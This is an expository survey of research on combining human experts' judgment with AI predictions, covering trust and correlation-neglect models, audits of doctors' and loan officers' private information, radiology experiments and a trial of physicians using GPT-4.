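The first version of the model assumes that people know how reliable the AI is and weight its advice accordingly. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same six researchers, drops this assumption and replaces the task of estimating a number with answering a yes-or-no question.

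Each side's evidence is now expressed as log-odds, which are positive for yes, negative for no, and further from zero when the evidence is stronger. A person who neglects the correlation multiplies the AI's log-odds by a number that represents trust, then adds the result to their own. A trust of 1 means taking the AI's stated confidence at face value, while a value below 1 is under-trust and a value above 1 is over-trust.

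The overlap above which a weak AI can do harm becomes 1 − trust/2. This cutoff is 50% with full trust, as before, but 75% with trust of 0.5 and 25% with trust of 1.5. Some under-trust can therefore offset correlation neglect, because a person who discounts the AI also discounts the evidence they are counting twice.

But under-trust also wastes new information. When half of the AI's evidence is familiar to the person, a fully trusting person with the AI outperforms the AI alone until the AI has 1.62 times the person's capability. (Capability plays the same role here as precision did above.) With trust of 0.5, that threshold falls to 1.41 times.

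Which effect matters more depends on who is stronger. It follows from the formulas in Kong and colleagues that someone who neglects the correlation is most accurate when their trust equals

best trust = *tH*(1 − *L*) / (*tH* − *L* × *tA*)

If there is any overlap, this value is below 1 when the AI is weaker than the person and above 1 when it is stronger. It is one third for the expert above and 1.5 for the layperson. The table applies the yes-or-no model to the same two people, who both neglect the correlation. The AI alone would be right 84.1% of the time.

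| Accuracy | Expert | Layperson |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alone | 92.1% | 69.1% |
| With the AI, trust of 1 | 91.9% | 85.0% |
| With the AI, trust of one third | 92.4% | 81.4% |

At a trust of one third, the expert does as well as a perfect user would, despite making two mistakes. The same scepticism makes the layperson do more than three points worse. Being wary of AI may therefore suit specialists who are better than their tools, but it is poor advice for people who know much less than the AI.

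### A test with crowdworkers

Kong and colleagues tested the model on ChatBench, an existing dataset in which crowdworkers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers answered first alone and then with help from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, two language models from 2024 that are far behind current ones. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers.

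Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4% with the AI. Workers using GPT-4o reached 85.1%, below the 88.4% it scored alone. Those using Llama reached 79.5%, statistically indistinguishable from Llama's own 78.7%. No workers were in the impairment regime, as the model would predict for people with much less knowledge of the questions than the AI.

The estimate of trust was 0.285, which Kong and colleagues interpret as workers giving the AI about a quarter of the weight it deserved. That probably overstates the workers' distrust. The researchers measured the strength of the AI's evidence by how often it got each question right across about 50 attempts, but the workers saw only one conversation, so they couldn't know when the AI would have been right all 50 times. When workers disagreed with GPT-4o, they followed it 70% of the time, which doesn't look like deep distrust.

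The workers would still have done better to follow GPT-4o more often. A simulated rule based on their stated confidence and the AI's record on each question followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy by 2.6 points. With Llama, the same kind of rule lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The workers could read Llama's actual reasoning, and Kong and colleagues suggest that this helped them spot some of the bad answers.

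The evidence on correlation neglect is less clear. The data reject the hypothesis that workers ignore the overlap entirely, but one estimation method suggests they perceived about a third of the true overlap, and the other suggests they perceived all of it.

The estimates of overlap are also unsettled, because the researchers' two methods disagree. Their preferred method gives 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, which would fit the idea that stronger models repeat people less. The other method reverses the order, giving 0.48 for GPT-4o and 0.37 for Llama. By the preferred method, overlap was highest in mathematics, at 0.20, and close to zero in physics and moral reasoning. The mathematics result is plausible because people and models learn the same standard procedures there. However, the preferred method uses the average worker's success on each question rather than what any one worker knew.

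ChatBench therefore supports the part of the model about laypeople. It can't show whether AI harms experts by repeating what they already know, because testing that would require participants who are better than the AI and share most of its evidence.

### How far the assumptions hold

The model assumes that the person and the AI each report only an average of their clues. In the house example, a fifth of the AI's evidence is new to the expert, which is a precision of 0.4, but under the formula the expert gains only 0.12. The rest is lost because the expert sees a single number and can't separate the new clues from the familiar ones. If the AI listed its clues, the expert could ignore the ones they had already considered and reduce their loss to 0.185 rather than 0.195, which would triple the value of the advice. The layperson would gain little from such a list, since nearly all the clues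 are new to them.

Every case in the model is alike because the clues are Gaussian (their errors follow a bell curve) and the overlap is fixed. In practice, an expert might have all of the AI's information about four houses in five and none of it about the fifth, a converted chapel. The average overlap would still be 0.8, and the harm from correlation neglect would be unchanged. But an expert who recognised the unusual house could ignore the AI on the other four and rely on it there, for a loss of 0.189. Experts who know the limits of their knowledge can therefore get more out of an AI than the average overlap suggests.

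The house example also assumes that the expert knows how precise the AI is. An expert who mistakenly believed the AI was as precise as they were, with a *tA* of 4 instead of 2, would have a loss of 0.240, nearly five times the harm caused by correlation neglect alone. An impressive-sounding AI could therefore be worse for experts than the basic model implies.

In another respect, the model understates the value of repetition. Experts get tired and overlook things. A radiologist who missed a fracture at the end of a shift may benefit from an AI that points it out, even though they would have recognised it at once on a better day. The model gives this advice no value because it assumes that a person working alone makes full use of everything they know.

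The harm to the expert in the example also depends on the assumption that the AI could obtain every clue the expert has, which fits an overlap of 0.8 with a *tH* of 4. A second valuer might be just as accurate but get half of that precision from private information, which the AI has not been given, such as the smell of damp in the cellar. This valuer's overlap with the AI is 0.4. With the same AI and the same correlation neglect, their loss falls from 0.200 to 0.176.

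## What experts still add: tests and evidence from lending

A bank or hospital can't easily measure how much private information its experts have, because the overlap coefficient of Amin and colleagues depends on evidence that nobody records. Comparing the experts' accuracy with an AI's doesn't settle the question either. A doctor might learn something from talking to a patient that isn't in the AI's data, but still be less accurate than the AI because they use the recorded data badly.

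### Swapping the doctors' decisions

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test that shows whether experts use information missing from the data, but not what that information is. Suppose two patients have identical records, and doctors admit one to hospital and send the other home. If the doctors are using only the records, swapping the two decisions should, on average, make no difference to how well they fit the patients' outcomes. If the real decisions fit better than the swapped ones over many such pairs, the doctors must know something that isn't in the records.

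The researchers applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors can assess these patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which is based on nine facts such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. They counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as correct if the patient neither died nor returned to hospital in that time.

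By this standard the doctors were right only 55% of the time, mostly because they were cautious. They admitted 86% of patients, though about 42% needed it. Admitting everyone with a score above 2 would have been right 66% of the time and still caught 97% of the patients who needed admission, compared with 99% for the doctors.

The researchers then formed 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine facts, swapped the decisions in about half of the pairs, chosen at random, and counted the errors. They repeated this 1,000 times. A swap changes the number of errors only if the doctors admitted just one of the two patients and just one had a bad outcome. That was true of 44 pairs, and the doctors had admitted the right patient in 42 of them, which would almost never happen if they were guessing.

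The doctors may have asked about blood thinners, for example, which make severe bleeding more likely but aren't part of the score. However, patients could get urgent treatment in hospital only if someone admitted them, so the decision to admit may have influenced the outcome it was supposed to predict. The study reduces this problem by counting readmissions, and a different specialist usually decided on the treatment, but the problem may still account for some of the 42.

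### Cases an algorithm cannot tell apart

Matching pairs are hard to find when records are detailed, and no two X-rays are identical. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore look for cases that are merely indistinguishable to a chosen set of algorithms. A group of cases *S* qualifies if, for every algorithm *f* in the set,

|Cov(*f*(*X*), *Y*) within *S*| ≤ α

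Here *X* is the recorded data, *Y* is the outcome and α is a small number. A covariance near zero means that, within the group, the algorithm's predictions don't rise and fall with the outcome.

The method sorts all the cases into such groups and checks whether the expert's judgment still predicts outcomes within each one. Where it does, a simple regression turns the judgment into a prediction. Alur and his co-authors prove that the regression's average squared error is lower than that of any algorithm in the set by at least

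4 × Cov(*Y*, expert's judgment)² − 2α

Where the expert's judgment has no relation to the outcome, the regression ignores it.

They tried this on 500 chest X-rays with eight algorithms from a public competition and three radiologists. The task was to spot atelectasis, the collapse of all or part of a lung, and the majority view of five other radiologists served as the correct answer. Overall, the radiologists and the algorithms performed about equally well. But on 148 of the images (29.6%), all eight algorithms diagnosed atelectasis, so none could separate the patients who had it from those who didn't, while the radiologists could to some extent.

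The published error rates imply that 106 of these 148 patients had atelectasis and 42 didn't, which makes it possible to count the cases:

| | Correctly cleared | Wrongly cleared | Right out of 148 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Each algorithm | 0 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 18 | 17 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 20 | 29 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 8 | 7 | 107 |

The radiologists had information that the algorithms lacked, but letting them decide these cases would have added at most one correct answer. Their opinions are more useful for adjusting probabilities. A patient in this group has a 72% chance of atelectasis before Radiologist 1 gives an opinion. That chance rises to 79% if the radiologist says yes and falls to 49% if the radiologist says no. Using these probabilities reduces the average squared error from 0.203 to 0.187. This reduction of 0.016 is somewhat larger than the 0.012 that the theorem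 guarantees.

In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) applied this method to the same emergency patients. Matching on identical records had split 2,893 of them into 669 groups, most with only a handful of patients. Grouping patients whom small decision trees couldn't tell apart produced seven groups. The doctors' decisions still predicted outcomes within these groups, but adding the decisions lowered the squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136 in 724 new patients, and the difference was not statistically significant.

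Consulting doctors selectively could still help. One policy left the decision to doctors for a single group of patients and automated the other 86% of decisions. It admitted 53.6% of the patients who didn't need admission, while doctors admitted 77.0%. However, it caught only 97.4% of the patients who did need admission, and guidelines call for at least 99%.

Untrained people can also have information that an algorithm lacks. In another experiment in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, people looked at photographs of teams that had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed which had succeeded. The best group of guessers was right 67.3% of the time, compared with 72.2% for an algorithm, but the guesses still added information. The algorithm had only 33 features taken from each photograph, such as the number of people, while the guessers saw the whole photograph.

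### Information that changes no decision

A doctor's opinion can make a prediction more accurate without changing the patient's treatment. Suppose that missing a case of atelectasis is five times as bad as a false alarm. The best policy is then to treat anyone whose chance of having it is above one in six. Among the 148 patients above, the chance is still at least 47% after any one of the three radiologists says no. The policy therefore treats all 148 whatever any one radiologist says, even though all three know something the algorithms don't.

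Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, turn this into a measure called boundary regret. It is the loss from keeping the AI's choice after hearing the expert, compared with the best choice given the expert's opinion. They prove that the value of consulting the expert equals the average boundary regret over everything the expert might say. The value is zero if no possible opinion would change the choice.

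They estimated this value for five radiologists reading X-rays for five conditions, and looked at the tenth of cases where each radiologist disagreed most with the AI. When a missed case and a false alarm were treated as equally bad, the radiologist's opinion had no value in 11.2% of these cases. For the same radiologists and images, the figure was 28.3% when a missed case was treated as five times as bad as a false alarm, and 97.4% when a false alarm was treated as five times as bad as a missed case.

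This matters when experts have time to review only some of the cases. When false positives and missed findings counted equally and radiologists had time to review one image in ten, choosing images by the expected value of the review raised accuracy by 8.8 percentage points. Choosing those where the radiologist would add the most information raised it by about 4.5 points, little better than the 3.9 from choosing at random. These gains are unusually large because the AI was much weaker than the radiologists, at least when judged against the majority view of other radiologists.

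### The "no free lunch" theorem

Two obvious ways to combine an expert's probability with an AI's are to average them or to use the more confident one. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that neither rule is safe in general.

The theorem covers yes-or-no questions and assumes that both parties are calibrated, so when either gives an 80% chance of yes, the answer is yes 80% of the time. It applies only to rules that are fixed formulas using nothing but the two probabilities. Unless such a rule essentially always follows the same party, it will in some situations be right less often than the less accurate party.

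A hypothetical set of 100 cases shows how this can happen.

| Cases | Expert's chance of yes | AI's chance of yes | Correct answer |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 60 | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| 15 | 80% | 40% | No |
| 15 | 40% | 80% | No |
| 10 | 40% | 40% | Yes |

Both parties are calibrated. Each gives yes an 80% chance in 75 cases, of which 60 are yes, and a 40% chance in the other 25, of which 10 are yes. Alone, each would get 75 cases right. They disagree in 30 cases, and the correct answer is no in all of them. In these cases the average is 60% and the more confident party favours yes, so both rules wrongly answer yes. Both rules also wrongly answer no in 10 cases where both parties give 40%, so the team gets only 60 cases right.

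Someone with records of past cases would notice that the answer is always no when the two disagree, and using that fact raises the score to 90. The theorem therefore doesn't apply when data on both parties' joint errors are available, because those data show how often each party is right *when the other disagrees*, which calibration alone does not. Knowing that the two parties' errors are independent would also help, but an expert and an AI that learned from the same sources probably share some mistakes.

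The theorem has one exception, which is when the expert is certain. If a calibrated expert gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100%, they are always right, so they can safely overrule the AI. A probability of 95% isn't enough, because the expert may be wrong more than 5% of the time when the AI disagrees. Peng and colleagues suggest giving one party the decision and letting the other correct only obvious errors.

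The theorem shows that a hospital can't assume a rule will work just because its doctors and its AI are each well calibrated. It doesn't show that averaging usually fails, and my example is contrived.

### A test on many kinds of question

Joint data may be necessary for a guarantee, but they don't ensure a large gain. For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 questions on specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and the detection of deception. More than 420 people recruited online and GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, answered them. The researchers used some of the questions to develop a rule for when to prefer the human answer, based on how confident the people and the model were, and tested it on 952 others.

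The AI answered 68.9% of these questions correctly, and the majority of the human raters were right on 49.9%. The best combination of the two reached 69.3%, about four more questions than the AI alone. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached about 78%. The AI's confidence was little help in identifying those questions, and on the deception questions it was no better than chance at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

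The researchers also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 questions where the AI was least confident, this "top-2" assistance raised human accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, which beat the AI's 37.7% by less than one question. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI's own answer was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain was not statistically significant. People mostly improved by adopting good suggestions, and the evidence that they caught the AI's mistakes is weak.

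All the human raters were laypeople, so the study gives little evidence about what specialists could add on the advanced science questions. People did slightly better than the AI on only one set of questions, which asked them to spot a hidden agenda in a conversation. They tended to recognise social manipulation, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats. Everyday experience may be a kind of expertise for such questions.

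### Loan officers and soft information

In lending, experts often have information about the particular case, which the online raters lacked. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. From 2021 to mid-2023, its AI decided every application. The company then brought back loan officers because a cap on interest rates had led the AI to reject too many applicants.

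The AI analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to approve a loan, how much to lend, at what rate and for how long. A loan officer then meets online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who handled the application, and makes the final decision.

The study covers 18,490 loans that officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended rejecting 61% of them. On average, the officers lent 161,846 yuan at 14.5% interest, while the AI had recommended 126,947 yuan at 18.2%. The researchers calculated the profit on each loan, subtracted the estimated profit on the AI's terms, and divided the difference by the amount lent.

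Officers did better than the AI on 52% of loans, but their average contribution was −0.5% of the amount lent because of some large losses. It varied with the circumstances:

| Circumstance | Associated change in the officer's contribution, in percentage points of the amount lent |
|---|---:|
| Officer used soft information | +0.2 to +0.9 |
| Personal connections or pressure to meet targets | −0.6 to −1.1 |
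| Complex application | −0.7 to −1.4 |
| Fatigue | −0.2 to −0.4 |

In lending, soft information is private information that is hard to put into a database. The researchers found it in the officers' notes, which might explain a lawsuit against the borrower or record that a son was willing to help with the interest. It was associated with larger gains when officers overruled the AI's rejection than when they agreed with its approval. Signs of pressure to meet targets included having approved fewer loans than colleagues. An application counted as complex if, for example, the officer had little experience of the borrower's industry.

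These results are plausible, but the profit on the AI's terms is hypothetical because it assumes that borrowers would have repaid in the same proportion if their loans had been smaller and more expensive. The calculation also credits the AI with profits or losses on loans it would have rejected. The researchers obtained similar results when they assumed that the company would have lent this money to other customers at its average rate. But the study leaves out applications that officers rejected, so it gives officers no credit for turning away bad borrowers whom the AI would have approved. The average of −0.5% is therefore a poor estimate of how much officers add overall. The comparisons between circumstances are more informative, though officers may write longer notes about borrowers they already have good reason to trust.

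### Separating coded from uncoded information

*Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2020) separates what loan officers know from how well they use the data they are given. The study uses more than 30,000 loans that another Chinese lender made between 2011 and 2015, before it had an algorithm for rating borrowers. Officers saw a file of coded information, such as accounts and bank statements, and could phone the borrower to learn more. The lender assigned borrowers to officers at random and charged everyone about the same interest, so the main decision was how much to lend.

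Liu first trained a model to predict repayment from the coded information alone. Giving the larger loans to the borrowers the model rated as safer would have raised profit by at least 38%. Liu then trained a separate model for each officer to predict, from the same coded information, how much that officer would lend. The difference between the prediction and the actual loan represents uncoded information, such as what the officer learned by phone. This difference strongly predicted how loans turned out.

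The officers therefore had useful private information even though they used the coded information poorly. Their decisions reflected only 25 to 56 of the variables in the file, while 147 helped predict repayment. They also overreacted to striking bad news, such as a very large negative figure in the accounts. This was a real warning sign, present for 28.1% of borrowers who defaulted and 15.8% of those who didn't, but the officers cut loans to borrowers who had it by more than the risk justified.

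The same bad news also led officers to gather more soft information. Liu argues that this is a sensible use of their time, because asking about a sudden jump in cash flow can reveal much more than asking about an ordinary month.

The method doesn't separate coded from uncoded information perfectly. If an officer uses the file in a way the model fails to imitate, the method counts the result as soft information. Loan size may also affect whether the borrower can repay.

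### Other lenders and stock analysts

A randomised experiment in trade credit, where suppliers let customers pay later, avoids some of these problems. As Chen and colleagues describe it, Costello and colleagues (2020) gave all the lenders recommendations from an automated system but allowed half of them more freedom to depart from it. Credit risk fell more for the lenders with extra freedom, especially on private clients without social media accounts. The system presumably had less information about these clients, so the lenders' own judgement could add more.

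More freedom can also do harm. Jansen and colleagues (2025) found that machines outperformed people at assessing car loans. The people had an incentive to underprice loans to win business, and they struggled with the data in complex cases.

Chen and colleagues cite a study of stock analysts by Cao and colleagues (2024), who built an AI analyst and then added human analysts' forecasts to its inputs. The human forecasts were more valuable for companies with thinly traded shares, many intangible assets, volatile earnings or a high risk of financial distress. The future of such companies is probably harder to predict from their accounts, so an analyst who knows the managers or the industry has more to contribute. The result shows that analysts have useful information, but not that they would use an AI's advice well, because the AI made the final forecast.

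### When private information becomes data

Whether information is private depends on what a particular AI receives. The emergency doctors knew things that the nine facts didn't include, but a hospital could add a question about blood thinners to its form. Organisations are most likely to digitise a fact like this if it is easy to record, comes up often and clearly affects the outcome.

Some of the soft information in lending is already digital. Chen and colleagues could study it only because officers had typed it into the company's system. The company's AI also already uses language models. Alur and colleagues' method works with free text too, so a model could learn from an expert's notes instead of a yes-or-no judgment. The lender could go further and transcribe its online meetings.

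The expert would then have less to add to the final decision, but someone would still have to obtain the information. A note about the son's offer exists only because the conversation turned to the family. AI systems can ask questions too, and may take over much routine interviewing. Experts are likely to keep an advantage longer where they must inspect something in person, where people confide only in someone they trust, or where a fact is so unusual that there are too few past cases to learn from.

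For instance, an insurance broker visiting a warehouse might notice pallets blocking the fire doors. The insurer could ask every applicant for photographs of the doors, but it would first have to know they were worth asking about.

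## How doctors weigh AI advice

A cloudy patch on a chest X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has a persistent cough, it is most likely pus from pneumonia. Without a cough, the patch is more likely to be blood, and cancer is a more serious possibility. A radiologist can look up the cough in the patient's notes, but many image classifiers receive only the X-ray. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested whether information the AI lacks improves radiologists' readings, and how well radiologists combine what they know with the AI's prediction.

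### The radiology experiment

The 227 participants were professional radiologists. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and 33 worked for a hospital group in Vietnam. They read X-rays of past patients from Stanford University's hospital system, estimated the probability of each possible finding, and decided whether it called for treatment or follow-up.

The AI was CheXpert, an academic classifier from 2019 trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. Every radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the AI's predicted probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The history consisted of the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. Most radiologists saw each patient only once. The Vietnamese group saw every patient under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart. Another 35 radiologists read each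 X-ray first without the AI and then with it.

Most of these findings have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists who had the X-ray and the history. They counted a finding as present if the panel's average probability was above 50%. The main results cover two findings: cloudy patches in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. The averages below are calculated from the published estimates. An error of 0.30 means, for example, that a radiologist gave a probability of 70% for a finding that the panel considered present.

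| Information | Average error | Average distance from the AI's prediction | Seconds per patient |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| X-ray only | 0.226 | 0.212 | 154 |
| X-ray and AI | 0.229 | 0.172 | 160 |
| X-ray and history | 0.217 | 0.211 | 162 |
| X-ray, history and AI | 0.221 | 0.173 | 167 |

Seeing the patient's history reduced radiologists' error by 4%, so radiologists have useful information that this AI lacked. Seeing the AI's predictions had no statistically significant effect on their error, although radiologists did take the predictions into account. Their answers moved about 18% closer to the AI's, and they spent slightly longer on each patient.

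The radiologists could have gained from the AI, which ranked patients with a finding above patients without one more reliably than 78% of them did. A simple statistical combination of the AI's prediction and an unaided radiologist's would have done better than 86% of the radiologists.

However, the AI's lead over the radiologists depends on using the panel as the standard. When the researchers used the other participants' opinions instead, the AI outperformed only 43% to 48% of radiologists. The effect of giving radiologists the AI also varied with the standard, from a 0.006 reduction in error to a 0.019 increase, and the average benefit was not large under any of the alternatives.

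On average, the gains and losses from using the AI canceled out. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that a finding was absent, and worse when its prediction was intermediate. It also helped when they had been unsure themselves, but made their readings worse when they had been confident, and usually right, that nothing was there.

### Two errors in using the AI

Agarwal and colleagues explain these results with a formula for how a radiologist's opinion changes:

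log-odds with the AI = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (the radiologist's own log-odds)

For a perfect user, *b* and *d* are both 1, and the AI's evidence includes only what the radiologist's own reading doesn't already reflect. The researchers estimated *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence less than a third of the weight they gave their own. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their reading, although both came from the same X-ray. This is a general form of the correlation neglect in the model by Amin and colleagues.

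To see what each error does, suppose a hypothetical finding affects 15% of patients. A radiologist puts the chance at 40% for one patient, and the AI then gives 40% too, based on the same shadow. The radiologist has learned nothing new and should stay at 40%. But because 40% is far above the usual 15%, someone who ignores the overlap would treat the AI's estimate as fresh evidence for the finding. With the estimated weights, the radiologist goes up to 50%.

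Now suppose the AI gives a probability of 5%, based on evidence independent of the radiologist's. The radiologist should lower their own probability from 40% to 17%, but with the estimated weights they lower it only to 34%. The same person can therefore give too much weight to an AI that repeats what they already know and too little to one that adds new information.

To estimate the weights, the researchers needed to know what each radiologist should have concluded. They took the cases that the same radiologist had read both with and without the AI, and trained a statistical model to predict the panel's verdict from the radiologist's unaided opinion and the AI's prediction. The model's answer represents what a perfect user of the AI would conclude, and the difference between that answer and the radiologist's unaided opinion is the evidence the AI added. For a radiologist who ignores the overlap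 between the AI's evidence and their own, the researchers measured the AI's evidence by comparing its prediction with how common the finding is.

The researchers then checked which measure of the evidence better explained the readings that radiologists made with the AI. The measure that ignores the overlap fitted much better, with a misfit score of 3.25, compared with 32.22 and 29.27 for two versions in which radiologists take the overlap into account. Because a single unaided reading is a noisy record of what a radiologist saw, they also used other radiologists' readings of the same X-ray to correct for the noise.

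The harm from uncertain predictions also suggests that radiologists ignore the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. A radiologist whose only mistake was giving the AI too little weight would move too little, but in the right direction, and would do no worse than without it. Ignoring the overlap can send a radiologist in the wrong direction. The researchers estimate that this could happen in 22.5% of readings. In those, the AI increased the average error by 0.042, while a perfect user would have reduced it by 0.085. In another 25.1%, ignoring the overlap made the AI's evidence look weaker than it was, and the AI reduced the error by 0.095, less than half of the possible 0.208. In the remaining 52.4%, the evidence looked stronger than it was, and the error rose by 0.032.

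The exact weights are less certain than the pattern of gains and losses. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (*Learning from an Unknown DGP*, 2026) tested the same kind of formula on 377 Americans who judged from photographs whether people were over 21, then saw an AI's recommendation. Two other models predicted the changes in opinion better than the formula did. Participants changed their opinions most when the AI contradicted a view they were confident about, whereas the formula predicts the largest changes among people who are unsure. Radiologists who see a probability may behave differently from these laypeople, who saw only which answer the AI considered more likely. But a weight of 0.26 may still partly reflect the choice of formula.

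### Why the radiologist or the AI should decide alone

The researchers also worked out whether the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist with the AI should decide each case, given only the AI's prediction. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and inferred from the radiologists' recommendations that a false alarm is about half as bad as a missed finding.

When the AI predicts with high confidence that a finding is absent, its prediction helps radiologists, but the AI alone does better still because radiologists only partly adjust their assessments to match. When the AI's prediction is uncertain, radiologists outperform it, and they do better without seeing the prediction. A radiologist using the AI is therefore the best choice in only a few cases. The AI doesn't save time either, so speed can't justify a slightly worse reading.

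For cloudy patches in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. If the cost is high enough, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without the AI. This calculation uses the radiologists' actual performance and doesn't depend on the formula for changing opinions. If radiologists used the AI perfectly, the best policy would show them its predictions far more often, so training might change these results.

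A hospital would find the policy hard to apply as it stands. It deals with one finding at a time, but a radiologist who opens an X-ray to check the lungs will also look at the heart. Radiologists who know they receive only the cases the AI couldn't settle may read them differently. Agarwal and colleagues also leave open whether the result extends to generative AI, which can give reasons as well as a probability.

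### Experience, skill and self-knowledge

In a study of skin images, Tschandl and colleagues (2020) found that the least experienced clinicians gained the most from AI support. Yu and colleagues, however, used data from the chest X-ray experiment and found that experience did not reliably predict the benefit.

The two results are compatible. The readers of skin images included general practitioners and trainees as well as dermatologists, while the chest X-ray readers were all radiologists. Gaining some specialist training may matter much more than going from ten years of practice to twenty.

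Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the chest X-ray data using all 227 radiologists and 15 findings. Average accuracy was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it. Radiologists with lower unaided accuracy seemed to gain more, but the association narrowly missed statistical significance until Martin also accounted for calibration, the gap between a radiologist's average confidence and actual accuracy. For example, if two radiologists are each right 90% of the time, one who is 91% confident on average is better calibrated than one who is 98% confident.

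Among equally well calibrated radiologists, those whose accuracy was one standard deviation lower gained an extra 0.69 percentage points from the AI. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained an extra 0.49 points. More skilled radiologists have less room to improve, but knowing the limits of their skill helps them decide when to follow the AI's advice. More accurate radiologists also tended to be better calibrated, so the link between lower accuracy and larger gains looked weaker when Martin considered accuracy alone.

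Both differences are about as large as the average gain, though half a percentage point is a small change for any one radiologist. The result is somewhat fragile, because neither association was statistically significant in a subsample meant to match the 140 radiologists that Yu and colleagues studied, and the association with calibration became indistinguishable from noise when Martin measured calibration differently. However, Martin measured skill and gain on different patients, so luck is unlikely to explain the result.

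### Harm from wrong advice

When an AI is mostly accurate, doctors' average performance with it shows little about how they respond to its errors, so researchers have tested this by planting wrong suggestions. In a study described by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), 27 radiologists with varying experience rated 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. Wrong suggestions misled even the most experienced of them, according to Health Imaging's *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance*.

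The size of the effect did depend on experience. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), who ran the study, reported the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to get the right answer despite a wrong suggestion. They also did at least as well when the suggestion was right, so their independence doesn't seem to have hurt their accuracy much. They still misread more than half of the images that came with wrong suggestions. These figures don't include readings without suggestions, so it's unclear how many of those images they would have misread anyway.

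A more recent experiment separates these possibilities better. The researchers changed 30% of an AI's breast cancer ratings by one category without telling the radiologists, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. When radiologists saw the AI's rating first, they followed the altered rating in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%), though some might have chosen that category without any advice. When they gave their own rating before seeing the AI's, they switched from a correct rating to the wrong one in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%), so the advice must have influenced them. Asking radiologists for their own rating first therefore gave little protection. Explanations of the AI's rating reduced both figures.

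An error of one category is easy to believe, which makes it a hard test. Many hospitals would not accept a tool that is wrong in 30% of cases, and radiologists who noticed its errors over months of use might grow more sceptical. The experiment measures how people respond to plausible bad advice before they have had that experience.

### What happens in a working hospital

Radiologists who use a tool for months may come to trust it more. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in an American hospital system as it introduced an AI for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. They interpreted more than 100,000 scans. At first they rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%.

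The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right. They may also have checked it less carefully, or the tool may have improved. The number of scans per radiologist nearly doubled, which could have left less time for disagreement, although they spent about as long diagnosing each one. Patient mortality didn't change, which is reassuring, but it is too blunt a measure to show whether individual readings got better or worse.

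In some cases, the radiologists overruled the AI and diagnosed a clot it hadn't found. Among those patients who had another scan within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI agreed in 54% of cases that there was no clot. Some of the original diagnoses were probably wrong, but 54% is not an error rate, because doctors treat clots and some will have dissolved by the second scan.

Individual radiologists also varied widely around the average. Some rejected half of the clots the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them. Women were six percentage points less likely than men to overrule it. Radiologists at one hospital differed this much with the same tool, so a general statement about how experts treat AI advice will be wrong about many of them.

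### Language models for physicians

The first well-known trial of doctors using a language model found little benefit, even though doctors can ask the model follow-up questions and read its reasoning, which they can't do with a tool that only gives a probability. This should make it easier for them to separate new information from what they already know.

Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written cases and asked them to reason towards a diagnosis. All could use their usual references, and half could also use GPT-4, then a leading model. Median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

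Some of the gap between GPT-4 alone and the physicians using it may come from the prompts rather than from how the physicians treated the answers. The researchers wrote the prompts for the test of GPT-4 alone, while the physicians had to write their own. The score also rewarded listing the evidence for and against each diagnosis, which a language model does without tiring. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that the physicians stubbornly ignored good advice.

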